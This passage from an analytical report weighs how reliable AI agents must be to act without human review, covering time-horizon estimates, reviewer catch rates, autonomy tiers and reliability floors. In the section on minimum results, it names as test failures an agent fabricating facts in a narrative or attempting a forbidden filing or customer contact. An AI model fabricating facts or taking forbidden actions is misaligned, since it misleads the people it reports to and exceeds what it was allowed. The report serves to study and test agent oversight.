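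Those last figures extrapolate the curve too far. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that a task's difficulty for an AI hardly changes as the time a human needs for it rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Within that range, length is a poor predictor of whether an agent will complete a task, so a company cannot find the tasks an agent completes 98% of the time by choosing short ones.

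METR runs each task several times, but a time horizon does not measure consistency. An 80% success rate on three-hour tasks is an average, so it does not show whether the same tasks fail each time.

Horizons are growing quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer evidence, published in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press account of that evidence. According to the account, models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon grew at the same pace, it would take eight or nine months to reach the task length at which Mythos succeeds half the time. According to the same account, models still fall short of people on work that needs judgement.

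Progress on real work may be slower. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal company data to put the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes for tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He reads Mythos's 80% horizon on METR's chart as about 4 hours. Part of the gap arises because METR uses the times of generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may finish a task up to ten times faster. Naam thinks the rest comes from benchmarks that favour tasks with clear right answers. All these horizons concern software and research, and this report has no comparable figures for refunds or insurance claims.

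### What agents do today and how well people check them

Companies publish how much they use agents more readily than how often the agents fail. Hsu and colleagues list several examples of use in finance. Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes a week, after human review. The bank DBS has agents that draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. At BNY, 20,000 employees are building agents. In the Stripe and DBS examples, the agents' output goes to a person. Hsu and colleagues' example of action without human approval is card-fraud screening, in which a model approves or declines a payment within milliseconds and can act only within preset rules.

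At OpenAI, the volume of agent work makes thorough review difficult. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, agents now do the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work for each researcher every day, up from half a day. More than two thirds of researchers run at least four agents at once. A researcher can still inspect the results, but probably can't check most of the steps.

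People also check less carefully when the system they supervise is usually right. Hsu and colleagues cite decades of research on this, from supervisors of automated plants to drivers asked to take over from a car. They divide autonomy into five tiers, from T0, where the agent only reads or suggests, to T4, where it acts without approval. An agent is in T2 if a person approves every material action, but it counts as T3 if the logs show that those approvals are reflexive. A T3 agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or a defined hazard arises. They think a well-designed T4 agent may be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup is unreliable.

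Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring the catch rate by planting harmless but wrong proposals among the real ones, blocking them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers notice. If reviewers catch 35 of 50, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% interval from 56% to 81%. If a review costs $2 and an error costs $100, the success rate at which review breaks even is then between 96.4% and 97.5%. Hsu and colleagues say that how such indicators map to autonomy tiers still needs field testing, and that reviewers need protection from being punished over the results.

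### Minimum results set in advance

Hsu and colleagues propose an Agent Reliability Profile, a document containing the claim that one agent, as one company has configured it, works reliably at a stated tier of autonomy, in a stated setting, for listed actions and under listed controls. Before testing, the company sets minimum results, called floors. A failed safety floor blocks the profile even if average performance is high.

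In their example, an agent that sorts financial-crime alerts operates at T2. It may read cases, draft a narrative and recommend a decision, but an analyst must approve before anything happens to the case. Its floors include never attempting a filing or customer contact and never fabricating facts in a narrative. The profile expires after one month or when the model, tools or controls change materially.

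How much assurance a floor of zero failures gives depends on the number of trials. If an agent attempts no forbidden filing in 50 scenarios, its rate of attempts is probably below 6%, from the bound 3/n for n trials. Hsu and colleagues leave open how many repeats are needed, and this bound could help a company decide for each floor. Frequent model updates would make the testing expensive, because a change that can alter tested behaviour ordinarily voids the profile, and the company must then collect the evidence again.

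None of the regulations discussed here sets a required success rate for agents. In April 2026, US banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on managing model risk. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but, as Hsu and colleagues note, has no scale of autonomy for determining how much. The risk-management framework from NIST, the US national standards institute, contains no threshold either.

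### The comparison with aviation

Rabanser and colleagues think reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy, and they suggest that a company set minimum consistency and safety scores before it moves an agent from a pilot into production. They take the idea from safety engineering. When certifying aircraft, aviation regulators aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but they allow milder failures to be more frequent. Risk assessments for nuclear plants likewise estimate both the frequency and the consequences of each type of failure.

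Demonstrating the aviation target by flying would take three billion failure-free hours under the 3/n bound, or more than 800 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly ten hours a day. Certification also relies on engineers analysing flight software, which behaves deterministically under specified conditions. Language models are much harder to analyse. The closest equivalent to flight software in an agent is the code around the model, and for the most severe errors a company will find it easier to remove a tool or block a call than to show that the agent almost never misuses the tool.

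Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is limited because people have not yet agreed on what counts as a failure for an agent, which requests to expect or which conditions a guarantee should cover. The comparison supports their case for matching the reliability requirement to the severity of the failure, but it does not establish how reliable a refund agent must be, and they do not propose a figure. They also warn that a company could use a good reliability score to justify deploying an agent too early.

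### Whether greater ability will settle the matter

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate testing unless a model never fails, in response to the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They expect agents to stay well short of perfect on realistic tests, because researchers keep building harder benchmarks as models improve.

The break-even formula supports part of the objection. For a single kind of request, it depends only on the success rate, so it doesn't matter whether the same requests fail each time. If better models raise the success rate on refunds from 90% to 99%, the company can stop reviewing them without measuring consistency. Before that point, consistency matters because if the same requests keep failing, the company can tell which ones need review.

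General ability is weaker evidence that an agent can act without review when errors are serious. A benchmark with a few hundred trials cannot distinguish an agent that succeeds 99.8% of the time from one that succeeds 99.98% of the time, though the second fails a tenth as often. On longer work, OpenAI's internal figures show that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own by the autumn of 2026, up from 23% in March. They still failed 54% of the time, while the 98% bar allows a failure rate of 2%.
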